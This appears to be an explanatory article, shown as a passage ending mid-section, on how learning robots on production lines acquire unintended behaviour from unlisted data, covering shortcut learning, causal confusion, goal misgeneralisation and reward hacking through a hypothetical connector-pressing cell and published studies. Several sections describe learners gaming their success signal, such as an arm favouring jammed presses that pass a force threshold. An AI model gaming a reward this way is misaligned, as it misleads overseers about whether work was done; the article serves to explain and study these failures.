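# Why self-learning robots on production lines can learn unintended behaviour from unanticipated data

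## How factory robots learn and what data reach them

A self-learning industrial robot takes some or all of its movements from a rule that software has fitted to data, while an ordinary industrial robot takes them from instructions that an engineer wrote. The data may be recordings of people doing the job, records of the robot's own attempts, or both. Robots that learn are a small and recent addition to the world's factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the total number of industrial robots in 2025 at a record 5 million, 9% more than the year before.

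Self-learning robots appeal to manufacturers because a factory can change its product without paying someone to rewrite the robot's instructions. But training uses whatever data reach the robot. On a production line, a lot of data that nobody chose can shape how the robot moves, such as a shadow in the camera picture or an operator's hand on the stop button. There seems to be no public record of a factory incident that investigators traced to such data. Most of the measurements come from laboratory robots and simulation, so how often this happens on real lines is unknown.

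### Scripts and learned rules

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey by researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, divides robot control into five levels. Robots at the first level follow fixed trajectories and simple triggers, and at the second a sensor can adjust some of the settings. Learning begins at the third level, with systems that solve a single problem on a single machine. The fourth level consists of models with broad prior training that engineers can adapt with little effort, and the fifth consists of robots that would take on a new job from an instruction or a demonstration alone. The survey also rated 324 of the broadly trained models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. The individual scores are rough because a language model assigned them, with a check against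 expert judgement, but the overall verdict of "limited and uneven" maturity is hard to dispute.

An invented example illustrates the difference, and later sections return to it. In an electronics factory, a robot arm presses plastic connectors into circuit boards. A camera hangs over the work surface, and the arm's wrist has a force sensor. Further down the line, a test station checks whether each connector makes electrical contact. An operator stands nearby with a stop button, and a production database keeps a record for every board.

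A scripted version of this cell might tell the arm to move above the socket, descend 12 millimetres and stop if the force passes 40 newtons. If the arm starts crushing connectors, an engineer can find the line responsible and change the number. A fully learned version has no such line, because the script is replaced by a *policy*, a learned rule that turns the arm's sensor readings into movements. Many real cells combine a script with learned parts. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the policy as π(a|s), the probability of making movement *a* in situation *s*, where the situation is typically a camera image and the arm's own position. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and learning means changing those numbers.

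One way to set them is *imitation learning*, in which the robot learns to reproduce actions recorded from people or other robots. A worker could guide the connector arm through fifty good insertions, and software would then adjust the policy until its output for each recorded picture came close to what the worker did. Collecting such recordings is already a business. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India who wear GoPro cameras so that footage of their work can train robots. But a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and small errors tend to accumulate as the robot drifts into positions that nobody recorded.

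In *reinforcement learning*, a robot learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the *reward*. For the connector arm, the designers might set the reward at 1 when the board passes its test and 0 otherwise. Formally, the policy should maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that shrinks rewards the longer they take to arrive. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, this means succeeding as often as possible, with some preference for doing so quickly.

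The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, so training also needs a way to judge movements made several seconds earlier. A second network, the critic, usually does this by estimating how much reward will follow from a given movement in a given situation. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation. If γ is 0.9 and a press succeeds, the final push gets a value of 1, the movement before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on back to the start. The policy then shifts towards movements with higher values. This calculation gives credit to any sequence of events that led to a reward of 1, whether or not the designers intended it.

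The published work most similar to the connector cell is a laboratory study by Luo and colleagues at Berkeley. Their robot arms learned to assemble parts of a computer motherboard and a car dashboard, among other tasks. Training for each task began with about 20 to 30 human demonstrations. A trained classifier labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and a person could take over the arm whenever it went off course. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the policies succeeded nearly every time. Policies trained by imitation alone on the same amount of human data were slower and succeeded about half as often on average.

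Many newer systems use a *vision-language-action model* as the policy. This is a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. An operator could type "press the white connector into the left-hand socket", and the robot might make a sensible attempt. Such a model can learn by imitation, by reinforcement or by both, and it has usually had extensive training before it reaches the factory. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, for instance, pretrained the model described in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Commercial use has begun in warehouses. Fortune (2026) reported that Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, says it has such a model running for paying customers, where it handles occasional difficult cases.

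### One turn of the learning cycle

A robot that improves on the job learns in a repeating cycle. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the full cycle for a fleet of 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, a Shanghai company. The robots restocked grocery shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes, which are demanding tasks but were not done on a production line.

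Each robot has one camera in its head and one on each wrist, and it receives an instruction in words. The policy turns the images and the instruction into a short series of movements, which the robot carries out before taking new images. If a person judges that the attempt is going wrong, they take over the controls or simply stop the robot. Either action is called an *intervention*. The attempt ends when it succeeds, fails or runs out of time, and only success earns a reward of 1.

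The robot then uploads the whole attempt to a shared store. Interventions go into the store as ordinary data, with the person's movements in place of the robot's and the same final score. A central computer draws a mix of old and new attempts from the store and uses them to update the critic and the policy. The critic produces a spread of estimates for each situation. Training uses a deliberately optimistic figure from that spread, but a more cautious one where the spread is wide. Every 50 training steps, the computer sends the new policy to all the robots, which use it for their next attempts.

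Four hours of this produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The average score across the eight tasks reached 0.95. On the four long tasks it was 0.91, against 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. Human evaluators graded the long tasks step by step and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try, so 0.91 is not quite a 91% success rate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the pooling of experience to 96 robots.

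In the connector cell, the same loop would need an extra step. After the arm finishes its press, the board moves on, and the test result appears some minutes later on a different machine. Software then has to look up the board's serial number in the production database and attach the result to the right attempt. Laboratory set-ups rarely need this step, because whatever judges the attempt usually observes it directly.

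### When the learning happens

Whether stray data can change a robot's behaviour depends largely on when its parameters can change. Engineers may train the connector arm for a week and then fix its parameters permanently, which produces a *frozen model*. Glare on the camera can still make a frozen policy miss the socket, but the arm won't learn anything from it. Anything the arm learned by accident dates from the week of training.

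Other robots are retrained periodically. In each round of Amin and colleagues' work, the robot attempted the task, and people labelled the outcomes and sometimes stepped in. The team then retrained the critic, followed by the policy, on all the data collected so far, and could repeat the round. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot's output more than doubled and its failure rate fell by roughly half. One of its jobs was folding cardboard boxes that a factory then used for packaging. Working in rounds gives people time, at least in principle, to check the data before the robot is trained on them.

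Robots that learn while they work, like Wang and colleagues' shelf-stocking robots, have little or no such gap. An unusual event can change the robot's policy within an hour or two.

Companies do not always make clear which of these arrangements they use. A robot that "learns on the factory floor" might never stop learning, or it might have practised next to the line for an hour and not learned since.

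### What companies have put to work

The best-known industrial case has this ambiguity. In November 2025 AgiBot (2025) announced that its "Real-World Reinforcement Learning" system was running on a pilot line with Longcheer Technology, a Chinese manufacturer of tablets and other devices for electronics brands. AgiBot claimed that its robots learned new skills in "tens of minutes" instead of weeks, coped with shifts in the position and tolerance of parts, and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. It did not say what the skills were, how many robots it used, or how many attempts the 100% was based on. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) placed the pilot on "an active line", but AgiBot itself made the weaker claim that the test took place in "near-production conditions".

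The claim about speed is plausible. AgiBot's chief scientist, Jianlan Luo, led the Berkeley experiments in which robot arms needed between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn each task. Tens of minutes would be a clear improvement, but without knowing the task, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference is due to an easier job.

Later announcements include more figures, though these still come from the company. In April 2026 AgiBot (2026) reported that its G2 robots were working on Longcheer's tablet lines in Nanchang, where they place tablets in test fixtures, remove them and sort good units from defective ones. It reported a success rate above 99% and a set-up time of 36 hours for the line. In June it broadcast six days of this work, and AgiBot (2026) counted 64,828 tasks with 99.99% success, which would mean six or seven failures. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots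 to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) described the same run as eight robots working around the clock. AgiBot reported a total of just over 64 hours of operation, but six full days contain 144 hours, so one of these descriptions is inaccurate.

By late November the robots had new customers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reported that the first G2 machines were loading and unloading trays on a chip-testing floor in Shanghai, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) described plans for dozens more at the glass and component maker Lens Technology. The robots are clearly working in factories, but it is much less clear that they learn there. The April announcement mentions reinforcement learning and checks in simulation but does not state when the learning took place, and the June announcement does not describe any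 learning during the run. Both are consistent with a policy that AgiBot trained beforehand and then froze.

Reimagine Robotics, a London and Sydney start-up whose founders came from Google DeepMind, markets its robots on their ability to learn. According to The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026), workers show the robot a task, watch it try, and correct it on the spot. At a plastics business, the robots learned to tend 3D printers overnight, removing print beds and operating latches, and the customer's staff later automated the washing and drying themselves. In a second project, three robots take apart old hard drives, and the company says it cut the time to prototype and test a new behaviour from about a day to about 10 minutes. It published no success rate with that figure, and no data on how reliable a behaviour remains after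 a month of corrections from different workers.

### What can reach training from one cell

The designers of the hypothetical connector cell would list the camera, the force sensor, the test result and perhaps some demonstrations as the sources the arm learns from. That list would be correct but incomplete, and the table below adds to it. The table's last column is a guess about a competent designer working to a deadline.

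| Where the data start | What can reach training | On the designer's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera | Position and angle of connector and board | Probably |
| Overhead camera | Everything else in view: the operator's hands, shadows, glare that changes with the shift, marks on a tray | Probably not |
| Force sensor | How strongly the connector resists | Probably |
| Force sensor | Drift with temperature, wear in the gripper, vibration from the next machine | Probably not |
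| Arm controller | Joint positions and commanded movements | Probably |
| Arm controller | Safety limits that cut a movement short, so that the log holds a movement the arm never made | Probably not |
| Test station | Pass or fail for each board | Probably |
| Test station | Retests, wrong passes, and missing results for boards that never arrive | Probably not |
| Operator at the controls | Demonstrations and deliberate corrections | Probably |
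| Operator at the controls | Personal habits, and each operator's sense of when to step in | Probably not |
| Stop button | Attempts that end early, which software may score as failures or throw away, whatever the reason for the stop | Probably not |
| Production database | The serial number that links a test result to an attempt | Probably |
| Production database | Supplier, batch, shift and rework entries, including those that someone edits later | Probably not |
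| Clock | Time of day, pace of the line, length of each attempt | Probably not |
| The arm's earlier work | Boards it has already bent or misaligned, which come round again as fresh inputs | Probably not |

Almost every device appears twice, so a list of sensors is a poor list of data. How the data enter also matters. The policy receives camera glare directly, while a wrong pass at the test station changes the score. Discarding an attempt changes the mix of remaining examples, which is the hardest effect to notice afterwards because the software has thrown away the evidence. If the arm started from a pretrained model, data from outside the cell also affect it.

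Interruptions and disturbances are common in such records. In September 2026, AgiBot (2026) released a training set of 11,430 recorded robot attempts and demonstrations from industrial and household tasks, including Ethernet-cable insertion. AgiBot labelled 10,684 stretches of human intervention and 26,493 stretches of disturbance in the set. A factory log not built for training may well contain the same kinds of events without labels.

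### Unintended behaviour, faults and errors

An *unanticipated data source* is information that affects what a system learns, although its designers did not plan for this. *Unintended behaviour* is behaviour that training produced and the designers did not want. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, vibration from the neighbouring machine might help the arm time its press, an unplanned effect that the designers would not mind. The arm can also learn to make poor connections from a planned data source, the test station, if the station lets them pass.

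The arm may begin to press too lightly because of a hardware fault, such as a worn gripper pad that slips, or a programming error, such as an engineer typing 14 newtons where the specification calls for 40. A new pad fixes the first, and correcting the number takes a minute. The arm may also have learned the light press from its data. Suppose operators habitually hit the stop button when a connector went in with a loud crack, although most of those boards were fine, and the software scored every stop as a failure. The arm then learned to avoid the crack by pressing gently. In this case the hardware is sound and the code works as intended, but the light press is stored in the learned parameters and will stay there until somebody retrains the arm on different data or with a different score.

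The causes can overlap. For example, a hardware fault can make a force sensor read too high during training, and the policy adapts to the false readings. When a technician replaces the sensor with an accurate one, the arm starts to press with the wrong force, and the repair looks like the cause.

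## Why a learner picks up cues nobody meant to teach it

Training can make the connector arm press twice whenever the tray is blue, a rule no engineer would write. This can happen because training favours any change that brings the policy closer to its target, such as a demonstrated movement or a high reward, regardless of why the change works.

Training takes no account of which inputs the designers meant the network to use. An engineer knows that the overhead camera is there to show the connector, but the network receives a grid of numbers, with nothing to mark which belong to the connector and which to the tray underneath it. If the tray helps to predict the target, training will tend to give it weight. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the system to use, is called a *shortcut*.

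Let Y be the target, X the intended input and Z a cue the designers did not list. Z is useful if knowing it changes the probability of Y even when X is already known. Formally, this means that P(Y | X, Z) differs from P(Y | X) in situations that occur in the training data or, equivalently, that the conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) is greater than zero.

This makes it possible, but not certain, that a policy will use Z. Z has to reach the network in a form it can process, and training has to run long enough for the network to learn the connection. Two rules may also fit the data equally well, in which case the random starting values of the parameters can determine which one the network learns.

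A policy can even use a cue that adds no information once the relevant factors are known. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analyses such irrelevant factors. Robots use them because they occur together with the relevant ones in the training data and can be easier to learn. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl. Part of the explanation may be that the network can only estimate the relevant factors from pixels. If that estimate is poor, a clear but irrelevant cue still adds information.

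### The tray-colour rule

Suppose the connector arm has to decide, after its first press, whether the connector needs a second one. The designers want it to judge by the seating gap, the space between the connector and the board. The gap is small and the plastic is shiny, so a rule based on the gap is right only 95% of the time. But tight sockets nearly always need a second press, and boards with tight sockets happen to arrive in blue trays while boards with loose sockets arrive in grey ones, so a rule based on tray colour is right 99% of the time.

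If half of all boards need the second press and the two rules make their mistakes independently, a gap reading that points to a second press means a 95% chance that the board needs one, or odds of 19 to 1. The colour alone gives odds of 99 to 1, so a blue tray multiplies the gap reading's odds by 99 and raises the chance to 99.9%, while a grey tray divides them by 99 and lowers it to 16%. The colour therefore easily meets the formal condition. It is also the more reliable cue whenever the two disagree, so the best use of both leads to the same decisions as the colour alone.

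Then the factory takes on a new supplier, who packs both kinds of board in whichever tray is available. The gap rule is still right 95% of the time, but the colour rule's accuracy drops from 99% to 50%.

Engineers normally guard against bad rules by holding back some of the data and testing the trained policy on it. Here the held-back boards would also have come in the old trays. In a test on a thousand of them, the colour rule would make about 10 mistakes and the gap rule about 50, so the rule that is about to fail would score better. A bigger test would not help, because it would only measure more precisely how accurate the colour rule is while colour and socket still go together. The statistical margin on the rule's 99% would shrink from about 0.6 percentage points with a thousand boards to 0.06 with a hundred thousand.

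### The evolved radio

A famous case of a search process exploiting an input that nobody had listed involves a circuit rather than a robot. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to design a circuit with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidates, then keeps and recombines the better ones. Each candidate was a physical circuit, built by a board of programmable switches that wired ten transistors together in the pattern the algorithm proposed. A computer measured the output.

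The task was to make an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage swings back and forth at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to do without one. His preliminary runs rewarded only oscillation and got nowhere, because randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore gave credit for a strong output of any kind, even noise, to get the process started. The score was

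a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and *k* a scaling constant. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits its target, and the ratio rewards a steady frequency. At or below 60 hertz a circuit earned only *a*, so that the 50-hertz hum of the British mains could not pass for oscillation. Layzell had foreseen one stray signal and blocked it.

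The computer gave each new circuit 5 milliseconds to settle and then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The whole test lasted 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, accurate to within 1%. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak output whose frequency changed erratically. Bird and Layzell tentatively concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Over 2 milliseconds, the signals were steady enough to earn a good score.

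A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board could serve as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone brought a hand close to the circuits, the output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell again if the person made contact with earth. An instrument for detecting static charge behaves the same way, which confirmed the very high resistance. Bird and Layzell do not report switching the computers off, which would have been the most direct test.

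Other circuits stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them, because current was flowing through it to earth.

The algorithm could not distinguish the parts of the laboratory it was meant to use from the rest, and it kept whatever raised the score. But half the runs solved the task as intended, so the shortcut was not inevitable. The scoring rule was also partly responsible, because it rewarded noise and measured each circuit for only an instant.

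The comparison with a modern robot is limited because evolution rewired the hardware and in effect built a new sensor, whereas training a policy only changes numbers in software. A connector arm can get unlisted information only through the sensors and records it already has, though a camera and a production database can still supply plenty of it.

Since then, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) have collected 26 more accounts of surprises from across machine learning in *AI Finds A Way*, most of them first-hand and previously undocumented. The accounts are good evidence that unplanned solutions turn up in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose them for being surprising.

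### Copying the last movement

A robot's own recent movements can be a misleading cue that is hard to avoid. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Its camera picture includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so in the recordings the light predicts braking almost perfectly. On the road, the network waits for the light before it brakes, but the light comes on only after the network brakes. If the engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian, and it drives better despite having less information. This mistake, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause, is called *causal confusion*.

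De Haan and colleagues illustrated the problem with the car and also tested it in experiments. In the video game Pong, they printed the player's previous action on the screen as a small number. Policies trained with the number made smaller errors on demonstrations held back from training than policies trained without it, but scored fewer points when they played. The paper also reports earlier results from a driving simulator, where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it but had about twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when the cue is the previous action.

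A vision-language-action model had a similar problem in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest for simulated household robots. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a University of Toronto master's student who worked on one of the entries, describes the failure. The model received camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its error on held-back recordings kept falling, yet the robot mostly jittered in place and occasionally jerked violently. The model had learned to predict the next movement by continuing the current one, so it had nothing to continue when the robot was standing still.

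An example with invented figures shows why the error looked so low. A ten-second recording with 30 readings a second has 300 steps, and in perhaps 295 of them the arm carries on roughly as before. A rule that copies the current motion is therefore right about 98% of the time. But one of its few mistakes is the first step, and a robot that gets that step wrong never reaches the others.

The team repaired the model by hiding the joint positions during training, 60% of the time at first and then less often, so that it had to learn from the images. The account gives no separate success rate for this change, and the entry's final score was only 1.78%, against 26% for the winning entry that Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) describe in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*. This is a believable anecdote, but it concerns a weak system. The team knew which input to hide only because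 they had already watched the robot fail.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a policy on a real robot arm to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but failed all 30 trials at 72 centimetres and all 30 at 90, because it had tied its movements to the absolute position of the arm. When the researchers removed the position input and retrained the policy, it succeeded 30 times at 72 centimetres and 17 times at 90. Adding two wide-angle cameras on the wrist raised the number of successes at 90 centimetres to 29.

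Giving a robot its own position as an input can still improve its performance. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of feeding this input into the same model on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Without it, the model succeeded 54.6% of the time. All five versions with it did slightly better on average, and the best reached 57.7%, the only gain that was clearly more than chance. The same sensor reading can therefore help on familiar tasks even though it can make the robot fail when someone raises the table.

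In an example closer to factory practice, a small add-on network corrects a frozen model. An operator takes over when the frozen model goes wrong, and the add-on learns the difference between the operator's movement *h* and the model's proposed movement *b*. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, prove that giving the add-on *b* as an input backfires. Because the target is *h* − *b*, the add-on can copy *b* with a minus sign and must then learn *h*, the operator's whole movement, from scratch. When the system adds the correction to the model's proposal, *b* cancels out, and a small network trained on a few corrections has replaced a large, extensively trained model.

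The effect was large in a simulated task of placing a thermal pad. The frozen model succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own, 95% with an add-on that did not receive *b*, and 40% with one that did. Guo and colleagues tested only the add-on without *b* on a real arm, which pushed plugs into a power strip, a task similar to the connector cell's. Two hours of human correction raised the average success rate from 10% to 53.3%, with ten trials for each of three plugs. Guo and colleagues call causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, seven years after de Haan and colleagues named it.

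### Camera positions and divided datasets

A robot can also learn to infer its task from the camera's position. Xing and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two instructions, recording all the demonstrations of each instruction from its own viewpoint. When they gave the arm one instruction with the camera at the other instruction's viewpoint, it succeeded 20% of the time. It scored 0.6 on a measure of how far it carried out the task associated with that viewpoint, where 0 means no sign of the shortcut.

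In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a starker result in simulation. When the viewpoint was swapped, their basic model never completed its assigned task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They then trained a version to predict a compact description of the next few moments, with details such as camera angle and lighting filtered out. This cut the shortcut score to 0.05, but the success rate rose only to 58%, so removing the shortcut did not by itself make the robot reliable.

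The experimenters created these correlations on purpose. Large robot datasets contain similar ones by accident, because they combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, camera and tasks. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data, but all three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from another laboratory's data.

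They also derived a formula for the simplest case, a dataset made of two equal parts that share no tasks and no viewpoints. The strength of the link between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variety within the two parts, measured as the sum of their entropies in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, C is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. This improvement is partly a matter of scale, because the viewpoint still reveals with certainty which half of the dataset a recording came from, but much more is left to learn after that.

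Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a broader set of measurements in *LIBERO-Plus*, but these are harder to interpret. They took models that did well on a standard simulated benchmark and altered one feature of the scene at a time. The table shows success rates for three of the models.

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% |
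| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% |

Changing the background hurt these models much less than moving the camera, although a few others in the study also did badly when the background changed. Having a wrist camera helped a lot. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) cites a similar contrast on the same benchmark, where a model with a wrist camera lost 19 points when the main camera moved and a version without one lost 67. The connector cell has a single overhead camera, so a knocked camera bracket could cause serious problems.

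But a fall in success does not prove that a model was using a shortcut. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) attributes most of the drop in performance after visual changes to the part of the model that works out where things are. If so, the robot is attempting the right task but misjudging the distance. Competently doing the wrong task is stronger evidence of a shortcut, and Fei and colleagues also found this. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models still tended to go for the soup. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one.

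Some newer systems cope far better with moved cameras. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that chooses occasional target positions for the gripper, on a hard LIBERO-Plus task that varied the camera and the arm's starting pose. It succeeded 94.8% of the time before anyone corrected it, and 99.6% once its prompt included examples of human takeovers. It did much worse on some tasks that needed fine contact, such as attaching a camera to a tripod, where its success rate rose from 0% to 50%.

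### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A learner can also learn a whole goal that nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that Google DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

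The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too. It moved skilfully around the obstacles but kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them as they arrived, and it scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the result came out of earlier research on how agents learn from one another and was not staged.

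*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. Ordinary breakdowns, in which the system loses its skills, do not count. For example, one agent simply got stuck when researchers turned its view of the world upside down.

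Throughout training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same movements and the same reward, so the feedback could not distinguish between them. Which one the agent learned depended on chance and on which was easier to learn with its network and training method. The agent's training also included predicting where its partner was, which may have made following more likely.

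Learning an unintended cue differs from *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward without doing the intended task, because the reward can be accurate. If the test station passes poor connections and the arm learns to make them, the reward is at fault, and it stays high while the boards get worse. Now suppose that the test station is accurate and that every board has a printed dot beside the socket. The arm learns to press next to the dot. When a new version of the board has the dot 8 millimetres further along, the arm presses on bare board with the right force, and the reward correctly drops to 0 at once.

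In that second case, continued learning might repair the damage, because every failed board now gives the robot evidence against following the dot. A robot with a frozen policy would keep pressing beside the dot until somebody stopped the line. Even with continued learning, the repair could take a while. Shah and colleagues also describe a simulated agent that earned rewards for chopping down trees and never stopped learning. It became good at chopping before it learned restraint, cleared almost all the trees in most copies of its world, and earned almost no reward for a long time before it changed its behaviour.

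### How far varied data helps

All these learners picked up unintended cues largely because their training data varied too little. If the trays had varied, colour would have been useless and the arm would have learned to use the gap. The colour rule does worse than the gap rule once more than about one training board in twelve comes in a new tray.

The experiments support this. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, to their real arm's training, its shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0 and its success rate rose from 20% to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, giving a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success. In another of Shah and colleagues' simulations, agents trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, but agents trained on longer episodes,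 which included periods without monsters, did not.

However, the effect of more varied data depends on which things vary together. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated dataset from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. One model's success rate on unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The added viewpoints made the data more diverse by any simple count, but they also made viewpoint a more reliable shortcut for identifying the task.

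Some shortcuts persist however much data the learner gets. In Guo and colleagues' add-on network, cancelling the frozen model is an exact solution to the training problem, so more corrections only reinforce it. Removing an input fixed this. Learned reward functions can have a related weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks that trained reward functions on people's preferences between pairs of attempts. The learned reward still relied on the wrong features after many comparisons.

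A flexible network can also keep a shortcut alongside the proper rule. If the new supplier's trays have a different shape, the arm may learn to use the gap on those trays and keep using the colour on the old ones. It then handles every board in the training set correctly, but its errors return when a third supplier uses trays that look like the old ones.

According to Shah and colleagues, a more basic difficulty is that designers have to foresee the relevant kinds of variety before the robot meets them. Many features of a factory stay fixed while a robot trains, and nobody can vary them all. The ones that do change often change together. A new supplier may bring new trays, a new batch of plastic and a slightly different socket in the same week, so a year of production records can look varied while each of these cues still predicts the others. Somebody has to separate them deliberately, in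 ways production would never require, such as by putting the old boards in the new trays.

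## When the signal that marks success is wrong

If the tray-colour rule fails on new trays, the arm makes bad presses, its reward falls and somebody notices. A fault in the *success signal*, which tells the learner that the robot has done its task, is harder to spot because the reward stays high. If the signal marks some failures as successes, more practice makes the arm better at producing those failures.

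### How a robot gets its score

Nothing in the connector cell measures whether a connector is well fitted at the moment of pressing, so designers have to pick something measurable that usually goes with a good fit. The table lists five options and, for each, a bad press that would get the top score. The last option is a *reward model*, a trained model that monitors a robot's attempt and scores it.

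| Success signal | What counts as success | A bad press that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Force threshold | The force passes 40 newtons | The connector jams at an angle on the rim of the socket, and the force climbs as it would at the bottom |
| Presence sensor | A light beam detects plastic at the socket | The connector rests on top of the socket without going in |
| Test station | Current flows through every contact | A half-seated connector touches well enough during the test and works loose a month later |
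| Human judge | A person looks at the camera picture and clicks "good" | From above, a connector that sits a millimetre too high looks the same as a seated one |
| Reward model | The model gives the attempt a high probability of success | The arm presses the connector neatly into the neighbouring socket |

An operator's stop can serve as a score too, and the robot's own work can affect which boards an inspector gets to see.

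On a scripted line, a test that wrongly passes a few bad boards causes a roughly constant loss, because the script does not respond to the test. A learning arm adjusts to the test results, so the loss can grow. Suppose half of its early presses are straight and half are tilted, and a press counts as a success when it reaches 40 newtons. Straight presses reach 40 newtons 80% of the time and then give a good board. Tilted presses jam, reach 40 newtons 98% of the time and never give a good board. At first, 89% of presses count as successes, but only 40% produce a usable board. Training favours tilted presses because they earn more reward. If the arm ends up tilting every press, it will record a 98% success rate and produce no usable boards.

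False positives are dangerous when the robot can reliably cause them. Random ones do much less damage, because no way of moving makes them more likely.

This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up without the task getting done. Layzell's accidental radio receivers were another case. Reward hacking requires no cunning, despite its name, because training reinforces whatever behaviour led to a reward.

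The classic symptom of reward hacking is that the average reward keeps rising during training while the average score on a separate measure of what the designers want falls. An engineer who regularly checks that second measure would catch this. A less obvious form, in which both averages rise, has appeared in robots that learn from reward models.

### Scoring by video

Writing a good reward by hand takes an engineer a lot of trial and error, and paying a person to watch every attempt soon becomes expensive. A reward model could replace both. It takes camera images and an instruction and returns a score, so the same model could in principle score work on connectors one week and cables the next.

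*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that grades a robot's finished attempt from 1 for no progress to 5 for a perfect result. Such a model needs to learn from failures as well as successes, but public robot recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations. The team therefore created examples of failure by pairing videos with instructions they didn't match. For example, they paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. The resulting training set held about 45,000 graded attempts.

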